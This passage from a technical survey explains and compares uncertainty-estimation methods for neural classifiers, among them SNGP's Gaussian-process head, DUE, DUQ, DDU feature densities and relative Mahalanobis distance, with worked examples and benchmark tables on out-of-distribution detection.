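var(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ̂ φ(x).

For example, suppose σ and τ are 1 and 100 training examples all have the same vector φ, of length 1. An input with this vector has variance 1/(1 + s), where s is the sum of the pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If every pᵢ is 0.5, s is 25 and the variance is 0.04. An input whose vector is at right angles to φ, as happens for distant features, has variance 1. But if every pᵢ is 0.99, s is 0.99 and the variance at the training examples is 0.50. Examples classified with high confidence therefore reduce the variance much less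 than examples near the decision boundary, so the variance does not depend on distance alone.

### Training and prediction

Training changes little from that of an ordinary network:

1. Draw W and b, freeze them, and set the precision matrix to τI.
2. For each small batch of examples, update the feature extractor and the output weights by gradient descent on the classification loss plus a penalty on the squared size of the output weights. Then apply spectral normalization.
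3. In the last epoch (the last pass through the training data), also add each example's p(1 − p)φφᵀ to the precision matrix.
4. After training, invert the matrix once to get Σ̂.

Strictly speaking, the features should stay fixed during the last epoch, because the formula assumes a single set of features. Liu and colleagues found that letting them change made no significant difference, most likely because they had already stabilized.

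Prediction takes one pass through the network:

1. Compute the features h(x) and from them φ(x).
2. Multiply φ(x) by the output weights to get the logits.
3. Compute φ(x)ᵀΣ̂φ(x) to get the variance. This takes about a million multiplications when D is 1,024.
4. Combine the logits and the variance into class probabilities.

The last step should average the softmax over the normal distribution of the logits, but that average has no closed formula. In the original SNGP paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) drew ten random sets of logits and averaged the resulting probabilities. This adds little time, because the network itself still runs only once. The 2022 version uses a mean-field approximation, which needs no random draws:

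p(y|x) = softmax( g(x) / √(1 + (π/8) · var(x)) ).

Liu and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly. With two classes, the formula gives these confidences:

| Variance | Confidence at a logit gap of 4 | Confidence at a logit gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Higher variance alone lowers confidence slowly, since a logit gap of 4 still gives a confidence of 0.65 at a variance of 100. The logits also shrink far from the data. In a GP, the mean prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of the input's kernel values with the training examples, so it approaches zero as those values do. Liu and colleagues prove that the mean-field prediction approaches equal probabilities for all classes as an input moves away from the data, provided that the features preserve distance and the kernel is exact. With random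 features, the kernel values fluctuate around zero instead of vanishing, so small logits can remain. In a one-dimensional regression test, the head closely followed an exact GP but added periodic ripples.

When all classes share one variance, the formula divides every logit by the same number. This can lower the confidence but never changes which class is most probable, so the variance doesn't affect accuracy.

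Confidence depends on distance from both the decision boundary and the data, so a low value can mean that an input is near the boundary or far from the data. In two-dimensional toy problems, Liu and colleagues noticed that the decision boundary influenced uncertainty computed from the probabilities more strongly than it influenced the variance. Their 2020 paper detects OOD inputs with the Dempster–Shafer score, K/(K + Σₖ exp(g_k)), which depends on the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them. If ten logits are all 0 or all 5, every class has a probability of 10%, but the score is 0.5 in the first case and 0.007 in the second. This sensitivity to size is useful for a GP head because logits near 0 can indicate that an input is far from the data.

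### Choosing the settings

The table lists the settings that Liu and colleagues used in the 2022 paper, along with signs of a badly chosen value. Most of these signs follow from the formulas above.

| Setting | Value used | Signs of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of random features, D | 1,024, or 2,048 for text | Too low: variance rises and falls in ripples as distance grows |
| Length scale, l | 2.0 | Too low: high variance even on held-out familiar inputs. Too high: hardly more variance on random noise than on familiar inputs |
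| Amplitude, σ | 0.001 to 30, depending on the task | Confidence on held-out data is well above or below accuracy |
| Ridge penalty, τ | 0.001 with a moving average | Too low: unstable matrix inverse. Too high: similar variance everywhere |
| Spectral bound, c | 0.95 for text, 6 for photographs, 10 for DNA sequences | Too low: accuracy below that of an ordinary network. Too high: distances no longer preserved |

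Liu and colleagues advise searching only over the spectral bound and the amplitude. Results were not very sensitive to the number of random features or the length scale, which they suggest is because the feature extractor adapts to the kernel during training. The length scale l determines how far an input can be from a training example and still count as near it. The 2020 paper writes the kernel as exp(−d²/(2l)) for distance d, while many textbooks use l² in place of l. At a distance of 3 from a training example, the kernel value is 0.01 for l = 1 and 0.11 for l = 2.

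The amplitude is chosen to minimise the log loss on a small held-out set, because a large network fits the training data too closely for the training loss to be a reliable guide. The amplitude acts much like a temperature that rescales the logits, so it mainly affects calibration and barely changes how the model ranks out-of-distribution inputs.

For the spectral bound, they recommend trying values such as 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 2, and keeping the lowest that preserves the original network's accuracy. With BERT, a pretrained language model, they constrained only one layer near the output, because they judged that pretraining had already made the other layers preserve distance well enough and that constraining them further might harm accuracy and calibration.

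The ridge penalty needs more care with large datasets. For ImageNet, Liu and colleagues replace the exact sum in the precision matrix with a moving average. Each step multiplies the old matrix by 0.999 and adds 0.001 times the new batch's contribution. This average settles near the contribution of a single batch rather than that of the whole training set, and the initial ridge fades to 37% of its value after 1,000 steps. The variances are on a different scale from those of the exact sum, so an amplitude tuned for one version is unlikely to work for the other. Liu and colleagues warn that the moving average can affect the matrix's quality in non-trivial ways and recommend small trials first.

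With more than two classes, one must also choose how to store the covariance. The full matrix covers every pair of output weights, including pairs from different classes. For 1,000 classes and 1,024 random features, it would have about a trillion entries. Using a separate matrix for each class reduces this to about a billion, and sharing one matrix across classes reduces it to about a million. The 2020 paper gives formulas for separate matrices. In 2022, Liu and colleagues used a shared matrix for tasks with many classes and replaced pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) with p*ᵢ(1 − p*ᵢ), where p*ᵢ is the probability of the most likely class.

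The shared covariance is a lower bound on the separate ones, although the paper describes it as an upper bound. If the class probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, then p(1 − p) is 0.090, 0.056 and 0.038. The most likely class always has the largest value, so the shared precision matrix is at least as large as any separate one, and its variance is no larger. Tuning the amplitude can correct the overall scale but cannot restore the differences between classes.

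Another design choice is whether to normalise the features before they enter the head. The 2020 experiments always used layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each feature vector to a standard mean and spread. A vector and the same vector multiplied by ten become identical after this step, so the head can't detect an unfamiliar input that differs only in the length of its feature vector. Liu and colleagues later found that performance was not sensitive to this step, but its effect is worth checking when unfamiliar inputs have unusually long or short feature vectors.

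### Inducing points and regression

Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), which van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in 2021, has the same two parts as SNGP, a spectrally normalized residual network and a GP head. It keeps the original kernel and instead summarizes the training set with a small number m of inducing points. These are artificial examples in feature space, and training adjusts both their positions and the function values attached to them. The predictive variance is low near the inducing points and high elsewhere. This approximation reduces the main computation from order N³ to order m²N, and it can become exact when m equals N.

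DUE first computes features for a random subset of the training data. It groups them into m clusters, places an inducing point at the centre of each, and sets the initial length scale to the average distance between the features. It then trains the feature extractor and Gaussian process together by maximising a lower bound on the log probability of the training labels. This objective rewards a good fit and penalises function values that depart from the prior. Training also adjusts the length scale and amplitude, so the user has fewer settings to tune. On CIFAR-10, using more than ten inducing points did not significantly improve accuracy or log loss. The extractor gathers each class into a cluster, so a few points can represent the whole dataset.

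Van Amersfoort and colleagues object that a head built on random Fourier features loses its uncertainty as the training set grows. The head has only D weights per output, and every example adds precision to some combination of them. Enough examples determine all D weights almost exactly, so the variance approaches zero everywhere, even where there are no data. They showed this on a one-dimensional regression problem with a gap between two groups of points. With 1,000 training points, SNGP's uncertainty was wide in the gap. With a million, it was indistinguishable from the uncertainty among the data, while DUE's hardly changed.

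Liu and colleagues ran a similar test and found a different fault in the inducing-point method. Away from the data, its average prediction depended on where the inducing points lay, whereas an exact GP's returns to zero. They note that a more modern version of the method may fix this. The objection to random features is more serious because it follows from the mathematics and concerns the variance itself. Classification may delay the problem, since confident examples add little precision, but a user with millions of examples should check that the variance remains high on unrelated inputs. DUE, which relies on inducing points, uses a separate GP for each class, and Liu and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for tasks with as many classes as ImageNet.

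A GP head can also predict numbers, which DUQ's classification loss does not allow. For SNGP, this means using a squared loss and dropping the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) from the precision matrix, so the variance no longer depends on the predictions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUE on estimating how much a medical treatment would change one person's outcome. The model predicts the outcome with and without treatment, and the variance of the difference determines which cases to refer to an expert. Calculating this variance requires the covariance between the two predictions. If each has variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, whereas treating them as independent would give 2.

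The data came from about 750 participants in the Infant Health and Development Program. The table gives the root-mean-square error on the cases that remain after the model refers others, chosen either at random or by uncertainty. TARNet is a standard neural network for estimating treatment effects.

| Test | Model | Error with random referral | Error with referral by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
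| Original data, 10% referred | DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Original data, 10% referred | Ensemble of five TARNets | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| Shifted data, 50% referred | DUE | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| Shifted data, 50% referred | Ensemble of five TARNets | 1.74 | 1.19 |

DUE had a lower error than the ensemble even with random referral, so part of its advantage is better prediction. Its uncertainty also seems more useful on the original data, where it cut the error by 47%, compared with 33% for the ensemble. The gap was much smaller on the shifted data, where the reductions were 36% and 32%.

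### Adding label noise

SNGP's variance represents epistemic uncertainty about the output weights, but not label noise, such as when annotators confuse two similar dog breeds. Heteroscedastic classifiers model noise that varies from input to input. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) describes them as networks trained to output both a mean and a covariance matrix for the logits. The matrix has a diagonal part, which gives each class its own noise level, and a low-rank part, which can represent classes whose logits vary together.

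HetSNGP combines the two methods. SNGP's GP head supplies the average logits and the epistemic variance, and a learned covariance represents the label noise. A husky that annotators often label as a malamute can then have a large learned variance but a small GP variance, because the training set contains many similar dogs. A picture of woven cloth should have a large GP variance. Both variances lower the model's confidence, but collecting more data would help only with the cloth.

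In HetSNGP, only the GP variance is designed to grow with distance from the training data. The training examples determine the learned covariance, and the classification loss does not constrain its value for unfamiliar inputs. HetSNGP therefore still relies on its GP head and distance-preserving features to detect those inputs.

### Predicting without random draws

Random draws require more computation when the logits are correlated, as they are in a heteroscedastic model. For C classes, the computer must first factorise a C-by-C covariance matrix, which takes on the order of C³ operations. Mucsányi and colleagues measured an overhead of about 7% for a thousand draws with a ResNet-50 and note that it would be larger for the small models in embedded devices. The mean-field formula avoids draws but only approximates the softmax average.

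An alternative to the softmax is to apply a function with values between 0 and 1 to each logit separately, then divide the results by their sum to get the class probabilities. One option is Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a Gaussian logit with mean μ and variance v, the average of Φ is exactly Φ(μ/√(1 + v)). Another is the logistic sigmoid, s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose average is approximately s(μ/√(1 + πv/8)). This approximation has the same correction for variance as the mean-field formula but applies it to each class separately.

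For three classes with average logits of 4, −4 and −4, a variance of 0.05 gives sigmoid averages of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.02. Dividing by their sum gives the first class a probability of 0.96. At a variance of 20, the averages are 0.79, 0.21 and 0.21, and the probability falls to 0.66. Dividing by the sum is a further approximation, because the average of a ratio is not generally the ratio of the averages, but it is exact when the sum does not vary. The paper also fits a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over class probabilities, to the averages and variances, so that measures such as mutual information can be computed without random draws.

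The network also has to be trained with the new output function, usually by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For their ImageNet tests, Mucsányi and colleagues took a network pretrained with softmax and trained it for another 50 epochs. They tried the method with SNGP, heteroscedastic classifiers and a Laplace approximation on the last layer. The new versions matched or beat the softmax versions on log loss and had lower ECE on ImageNet in all three cases.

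Part of this gain comes from the new training loss, which improved the underlying networks even without logit variance. Comparing the formula with sampling in a single trained model isolates the formula's effect. For the Laplace model with sigmoids, ECE was 0.010 with the formula and 0.015 with a thousand draws. With Φ, the values were 0.011 and 0.012, respectively. The formula can therefore replace sampling without a loss of calibration, at least for that model.

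The formula uses only the variance of each logit and ignores correlations between classes. This loses no information for an SNGP head with one shared variance, but in a heteroscedastic model it discards the low-rank part of the covariance, which represents the classes that annotators tend to confuse.

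## Scoring inputs by class centres or feature density

A GP head compares an input with the whole training set, summarised in a precision matrix or a set of inducing points. If each class occupies one compact region of feature space, a single centre or a Gaussian around the class mean can represent it. A simpler score can then measure how well an input's features fit the nearest centre or Gaussian. DUQ builds the class centres into the network and trains them with it. Density methods such as deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) train an ordinary classifier and fit the Gaussians afterwards.

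### DUQ's output layer

DUQ replaces the ordinary output layer with a radial basis function (RBF) layer, whose outputs depend on distances to stored points. Each class c has a centre e_c, which is a vector of n numbers, and a weight matrix W_c that maps the features into the same space as the centre. The score for the class is

K_c(x) = exp( −‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nl²) ),

where l is a length scale. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose l = 0.1 for their image experiments because it gave the highest validation accuracy. At that setting, a typical gap of 0.05 per coordinate gives a score of 0.88, a gap of 0.1 gives 0.61, and a gap of 0.3 gives 0.01. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and uses the distance to that class's centre as its uncertainty. Because each class has its own matrix, one class can ignore a feature that another class needs.

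Unlike softmax probabilities, DUQ's scores don't have to sum to 1, so they can all be close to 0 when an input fits none of the classes.

The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

L = −Σ_c [ y_c ln K_c + (1 − y_c) ln(1 − K_c) ],

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With two classes, a score of 0.61 for the correct one and 0.01 for the other gives a loss of 0.50. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 5.55. Training therefore moves each example towards its own centre and away from the rest.

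Gradient descent updates the feature extractor and the matrices, but not the centres. Each centre is a moving average of the examples in its class. After every batch, DUQ computes

N_c ← γN_c + (1 − γ) · (number of examples of class c in the batch),

m_c ← γm_c + (1 − γ) · (sum of W_c h(x) over those examples),

and sets e_c = m_c/N_c. The constant γ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999. At 0.99, a batch's influence halves after about 69 steps, so the centres follow the features slowly. Researchers had tried RBF output layers in the 1990s and largely dropped them, because the centres were unstable and the gradients vanished when the scores saturated. The moving average addresses the instability and the yes-or-no loss addresses the vanishing gradients. DUQ also needs a penalty on the size of the weights, since otherwise the centres keep drifting apart.

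### The 2020 comparison with ensembles

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUQ on two pairs of datasets known to be difficult. They trained a small three-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and used MNIST digits as OOD inputs. They also trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as OOD inputs. The table gives the AUROC for each pair. The ensembles used the same feature extractors with ordinary output layers.

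| Method | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| DUQ without the gradient penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with the gradient penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.861 | 0.933 |

DUQ far outperformed the ensemble on the clothing task, and nearly all of its advantage came from the output layer rather than the penalty. On CIFAR-10 the penalty was essential, since DUQ without it did worse than a single softmax network. The ensemble led DUQ by 0.006 there, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.013 across DUQ's training runs. An ensemble of fifteen networks reached 0.942. The researchers suspect that ensembles did better on CIFAR-10 because more complicated data give the members more ways to differ while still fitting the training set. The ensembles were also more accurate on familiar images,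 with 93.6% against DUQ's 92.4% on clothing and 95.2% against 93.2% on CIFAR-10.

The strength λ of the gradient penalty is hard to tune, because choosing it by accuracy leads to a small value and real applications have no OOD test set to tune on. For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the λ whose uncertainty best separated correct from incorrect predictions on the validation images. This method needs no OOD data, and the chosen value also worked well on SVHN.

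### Ambiguous inputs and large numbers of classes

DUQ uses one score for both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the centres for 4 and 9 are 0.6 apart per coordinate, and a scrawl that could be either digit lies halfway between them. Its score is 0.01 for both classes. A picture of a shoe that lies 0.3 per coordinate from the centre for 4, and farther from all the others, also has a highest class score of 0.01. Mukhoti and colleagues raise this as an objection to DUQ. The network can reduce the problem by placing the centres of overlapping classes close together, and van Amersfoort and colleagues saw it do this on a toy problem with two overlapping clusters. They acknowledge that DUQ has no formal way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

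The yes-or-no loss has also been hard to use with many classes. Mukhoti and colleagues left DUQ out of their CIFAR-100 comparison because training did not converge. Barbu and Mou (2021), in *The Compact Support Neural Network*, did train it on CIFAR-100, using the original DUQ code and a search over length scales and penalties. But its test error was 31.6%, against 26.2% for a standard network, and its average AUROC on three OOD datasets was 0.737, against 0.766. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, dropped DUQ from their ImageNet tests because of memory and stability problems. DUQ needs so much memory because every class has its own matrix. If the features and centres both have 512 entries, a thousand classes require about 262 million weights in the output layer alone.

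### From a shared covariance to one Gaussian per class

Density methods avoid these training problems because they leave the softmax classifier as it is. The best-known one uses the Mahalanobis distance, which Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed for OOD detection in 2018. Write z for the features h(x), μ_c for the average features of class c, and Σ for a covariance matrix averaged over the classes in proportion to their size. Then

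MD_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

and the uncertainty score is the smallest MD_c over all classes. In one dimension, MD_c is the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the class mean. In several dimensions, a deviation counts for more in a direction where the training features vary little.

The shared covariance assumes that every class has the same spread and orientation. DDU drops this assumption:

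1. Train a softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization.
2. Pass the training set through it once and compute, for each class, the mean μ_c, the covariance Σ_c and the class's share w_c of the examples.
3. For a new input, compute the density q(z) = Σ_c w_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), where N is the Gaussian density

N(z; μ, Σ) = exp(−½(z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)) / √((2π)^d |Σ|)

for d features. A low density indicates an unfamiliar input. The labels determine which Gaussian each training example belongs to, so fitting needs no repeated passes and no OOD data. Statisticians call this procedure Gaussian discriminant analysis.

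Mukhoti and colleagues also make two small changes to the residual network so that it discards less information. In blocks that halve the resolution, the standard shortcut connection uses only one pixel from each two-by-two patch, so they average the patch instead. They also replace ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

A two-dimensional example shows how the covariance affects the score. Classes A and B have the same number of training examples. A has mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in both directions. B has mean (10, 0), a horizontal variance of 9 and a vertical variance of 1. The shared covariance therefore has a horizontal variance of 5 and a vertical variance of 1.

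| Features | Smallest MD with shared covariance | Squared distance to A, own covariance | Squared distance to B, own covariance | DDU density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | 1 | 9 | 0.049 |
| (4, 0) | 3.2 | 16 | 4 | 0.0036 |
| (−4, 0) | 3.2 | 16 | 21.8 | 0.000027 |

With a shared covariance, the points (4, 0) and (−4, 0) get the same score because both are 4 units from A's mean. But B is a wide class, so (4, 0) is only two standard deviations from its mean, while (−4, 0) is at least four standard deviations from either mean. DDU estimates a separate covariance for each class, and its density is 133 times lower at (−4, 0) than at (4, 0). Estimating these covariances is easy in two dimensions but much harder in several hundred.

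### Why DDU keeps two scores

The same Gaussians can also classify. At (−4, 0), class A's density is about 54 times B's, which makes the probability of A 98%. Class probabilities depend only on the ratio of the densities, so one class can have a probability close to 1 even where both densities are tiny. An ambiguous input, such as a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9, can have a high density if the training set contains many like it. Familiarity and ambiguity therefore need separate scores. DDU checks the density first and treats the input as unfamiliar if it is low, in which case the class probabilities should not be trusted. When the density is high, the entropy of the softmax probabilities indicates whether the input is clear or ambiguous.

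A single network's softmax entropy cannot measure both how ambiguous an input is and how unfamiliar it is. In the earlier example of two networks that disagree about an unfamiliar input, each network has much lower entropy on that input than on an ambiguous one, so a user with only one network would wrongly rank the ambiguous input as less familiar. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if an ensemble has the same predictive entropy on two inputs but higher mutual information on one of them, at least one member must have lower softmax entropy on that input than on the other.

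Dirty-MNIST was built to expose the problem by adding ambiguous images, which are rare in standard benchmarks. It mixes the 60,000 ordinary MNIST training digits with 60,000 blends of digit pairs, which were produced by a generative model and labelled using an existing ensemble's predictions. Three networks were trained on this mixture, and Fashion-MNIST served as the out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

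| Network | ECE | AUROC of softmax entropy | AUROC of feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small early convolutional network | 0.022 | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.021 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.023 | 0.830 | 0.999 |

All three networks were well calibrated on the digits, so their softmax probabilities represented the ambiguity well. Softmax entropy was a mediocre OOD detector in all three because many pictures of clothing had the same entropy as ambiguous digits. In the ResNet, feature density separated clothing from digits almost perfectly. It did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, whose densities overlapped, so softmax entropy was still needed for that.

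In a second experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether the density indicates less epistemic uncertainty as training data are added. When they increased the training set from 10% to 100% of CIFAR-10, the average log density of the test images rose from −1,715 to −325, and the mutual information of a five-network ensemble fell from 0.46 to 0.05. The softmax entropy of a single network showed no steady trend.

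The 2024 ImageNet benchmark independently supports using separate scores. Mucsányi and colleagues split the predictive entropy of twelve methods, including deep ensembles and SNGP, into aleatoric and epistemic parts. In every method, the two parts ordered the images in much the same way, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78. Pairing a Mahalanobis score with the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier instead gave a correlation of only 0.15.

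### The objective mismatch

It might seem wasteful to keep the softmax layer once the Gaussians are available, since they provide class probabilities too. Mukhoti and colleagues give a mathematical reason for keeping both. For any model of features and labels,

ln q(y, z) = ln q(y | z) + ln q(z).

The term ln q(y | z) measures how well the model predicts labels from features, and ln q(z) measures how well it describes the features. Fitting one Gaussian to each class maximises the average of their sum. At that maximum, the gradients of the two terms cancel, but neither has to be zero. If they are not zero, a small change to the Gaussians that improves classification will worsen the density estimate.

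The conflict comes from overlapping classes. To give an ambiguous input a probability near 50%, two Gaussians have to overlap broadly around it, which usually means making them wider than the data. But a good density estimate needs Gaussians that fit the data tightly. The researchers illustrated this with three classes in two dimensions and 4% of the labels wrong. The table gives the average negative log probability, so lower is better.

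| Mixture fitted to maximise | Loss on labels given features | Loss on features |
|---|---|---|
| ln q(y \| z), as a classifier | 0.179 | 5.300 |
| ln q(y, z), one Gaussian per class | 0.217 | 4.758 |
| ln q(z), as a density model | not applicable | 4.707 |

The model fitted as a classifier had the lowest loss on the labels but was clearly the worst description of the features. DDU's class-wise Gaussians were nearly as good as the best density model but were overconfident on an ambiguous point. On CIFAR-10, replacing the softmax layer with the Gaussians hardly changed accuracy (95.9% against 96.0%) but raised ECE from 0.022 to 0.041, before any recalibration.

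The conflict between classification and density estimation disappears when the classes form well-separated clusters, because the same Gaussians are then best for both. It also depends on having one Gaussian per class. A mixture with a very narrow Gaussian on every training example would fit both the labels and the features of the training set, though it would be useless on new inputs. For the simple mixtures people fit in practice, and for data with real ambiguity, it makes sense to classify with the softmax layer and use the Gaussians only for density.

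### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning tests whether an uncertainty score identifies inputs the model can learn from. Researchers train the model on a few labelled examples, label the inputs with the highest scores, retrain the model and repeat. A good score should be low for inherently ambiguous inputs, because labelling them teaches the model little.

On MNIST, Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and added five at a time. The table shows how many labels each method needed to reach 90% test accuracy.

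| Score used to choose examples | Labels needed for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mutual information of a three-network ensemble | 155 |
| DDU feature density | 160 |
| Predictive entropy of the same ensemble | 185 |
| Softmax entropy of one network | 245 |

DDU was one round of labelling behind the ensemble's mutual information, a gap too small to matter. It was also competitive with ensembles on CIFAR-10, in an experiment that went from 1,000 to 20,000 labels.

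The differences were greater when the unlabelled pool contained 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while the network using softmax entropy never got much above 50%. DDU and the ensemble's mutual information clearly outperformed SNGP, DUQ and the ensemble's predictive entropy, all of which respond to ambiguity as well as unfamiliarity. The researchers chose this extreme ratio to expose that weakness. Still, unfiltered real data may well contain many blurred or mislabelled examples, and a score that doesn't respond to ambiguity reduces the number of labels needed there.

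### Where density scores fail

A density model can only use the information in the features. On Dirty-MNIST, VGG-16, which has no residual connections, gave digits and clothing overlapping densities, and the AUROC was 0.89 instead of 0.999. DDU also clearly beat VGG-16's density in the active-learning test with ambiguous digits. On CIFAR-100, VGG-16's density detected SVHN images slightly less well than its softmax entropy did (AUROC 0.757 against 0.767). Mukhoti and colleagues attribute these results to feature collapse, but the comparison with ResNet-18 does not isolate the cause, because the two networks differ in both architecture and spectral normalization.

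Covariance estimates fail when a class has fewer examples than features. A covariance matrix computed from m examples has at most m − 1 directions with non-zero variance, so in this case it is singular and lacks the inverse that the density formula requires. Adding a small constant to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible, but the score may then depend mostly on that constant. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 1% of Dirty-MNIST, each class had about 120 examples for 512 features, which left at least 393 directions with no measured variance. The average log density of familiar test images was about −270 trillion, compared with −1,279 when they used 10% of the data, or about 1,200 examples per class. The directions without measured variance probably explain the difference, since even a tiny deviation in a direction of almost no variance produces an enormous distance.

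Datasets with many classes often have fewer training images per class than features, which makes each class's covariance singular. CIFAR-100 provides 500 training images per class, while the wide residual network that Mukhoti and colleagues used has 640 features. Their density still detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.875, so a singular covariance does not always make the score useless. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. Müller and Hein (2025) report in *Mahalanobis++* that attempts to use separate Gaussians as an add-on for ImageNet classifiers have so far been unsuccessful. In the 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, DDU was the worst of the tested methods at distinguishing mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.675. The benchmark does not isolate the reason, and corrupted photographs are a case of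 dataset shift rather than new classes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that DDU's success on small images carries over to large datasets.

Sharing one covariance across classes makes estimation much easier but assumes that each class's feature vectors are spread in a similar way. Müller and Hein found that this assumption fails badly in several strong ImageNet models. The lengths of the feature vectors varied far more, both within and between classes, than Gaussians with a shared covariance would allow. Longer vectors tended to get higher uncertainty scores, whether or not the images were familiar. Pictures of a single flat colour often produce short vectors, so the detector accepted some of them as familiar. Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians reduced the problem. With the detector set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of OOD images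 it missed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, averaged over 44 models.

Even a perfect density estimate would not measure whether a prediction is right. In the 2024 benchmark, the Mahalanobis score could not distinguish correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and it was uncorrelated with disagreement among human annotators. This separation is useful when the score is paired with another, but a hospital that referred cases to doctors by density alone would miss familiar-looking scans that the classifier is likely to misclassify, and would refer unusual scans that it classifies correctly.

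### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score is also weak on near-OOD inputs, and Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) analysed why in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. The distance adds up the squared deviations in every direction of feature space, each divided by the variance in that direction. When they trained a network on CIFAR-100 and tested it on CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-10 images stood out only in the 120 or so directions with the largest variance. In the other directions, the two sets of images had similar distances, which added noise to the total.

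Including uninformative directions in the distance can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. If the features of familiar inputs are Gaussian, each direction adds 1 to the distance on average, with a variance of 2. The total then has a standard deviation of 15.5 over 120 directions and 35.8 over 640. An unfamiliar image that adds 30 to the total would stand out by 1.9 standard deviations if the score used only the 120 informative directions, but by only 0.8 if it used all 640.

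Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term:

RMD_c(z) = MD_c(z) − MD₀(z).

MD₀ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, regardless of class. The score is the smallest RMD_c. In directions where the classes do not differ, the class Gaussians and the background Gaussian are nearly identical, so their contributions cancel, leaving the directions that distinguish the classes.

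On networks trained from scratch, the change improved AUROC on all three of the researchers' tests:

| Familiar and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Largest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| DNA from known and new bacteria | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |

The relative score improves substantially on the ordinary distance in two of the tests, but it improves on plain softmax confidence by at most 0.025 AUROC. In the DNA test, the ordinary distance's AUROC fell from 0.66 early in training to 0.53 at the end, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The relative score's AUROC rose with accuracy and then levelled off. Using the relative score made little difference for most of the large pretrained models that Ren and colleagues fine-tuned on the familiar classes,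 perhaps because fine-tuning had already removed many of the uninformative directions.

The subtraction can also hide how unusual an input is, as the earlier example shows. The background Gaussian for classes A and B has mean (5, 0) and variances of 30 and 1. At A's mean, (0, 0), the relative score is 0 − 0.83 = −0.83. At (0, 6), which is six standard deviations above both class means, it is 36 − 36.83 = −0.83. The two points get the same score because the classes do not differ vertically. The relative score therefore suits inputs that resemble the known classes, and a user who also expects very strange inputs should check that the score detects them.

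*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) confirmed that the ordinary distance performs poorly on near-OOD images. It also found that adjusting the covariance dynamically improved both the ordinary and the relative score.

### New kinds of RBF network

Other researchers have returned to DUQ's idea of building distance into the classifier. Barbu and Mou use neurons whose output is exactly zero outside a ball. A parameter α turns an ordinary ReLU neuron into one of these:

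f(z) = max(0, α(R − ‖z‖² − ‖w‖²) + 2wᵀz).

At α = 0, this is a ReLU neuron with weights 2w. At α = 1, it becomes max(0, R − ‖z − w‖²), which is positive only inside a ball of radius √R around w. Training starts from an ordinary network and raises α gradually, because distance-based neurons are difficult to train from scratch. On CIFAR-100, the full version had a test error of 24.5% and an average AUROC of 0.805, compared with 31.6% and 0.737 for DUQ. An ensemble of five networks had a lower error, 22.4%, and almost the same AUROC, 0.804. The ball is in feature space, so an unfamiliar image can still get a confident prediction if its features fall inside it.

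In *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025) object that DUQ's only distance-based layer sits on top of ordinary layers that may already have collapsed the features. They stack several RBF layers instead. Each layer measures how close its input is to a set of learned centres and outputs a weighted sum of those closeness values. An input far from every centre produces a vector of zeros.

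With plain training, the network learns centres for all classes but one, leaves the remaining class mapped to zero, and places a centre at zero in the last layer to recognise it. This classifies the training data correctly, but unfamiliar inputs also map to zero, so the network confidently assigns them to that class instead of marking them as uncertain.

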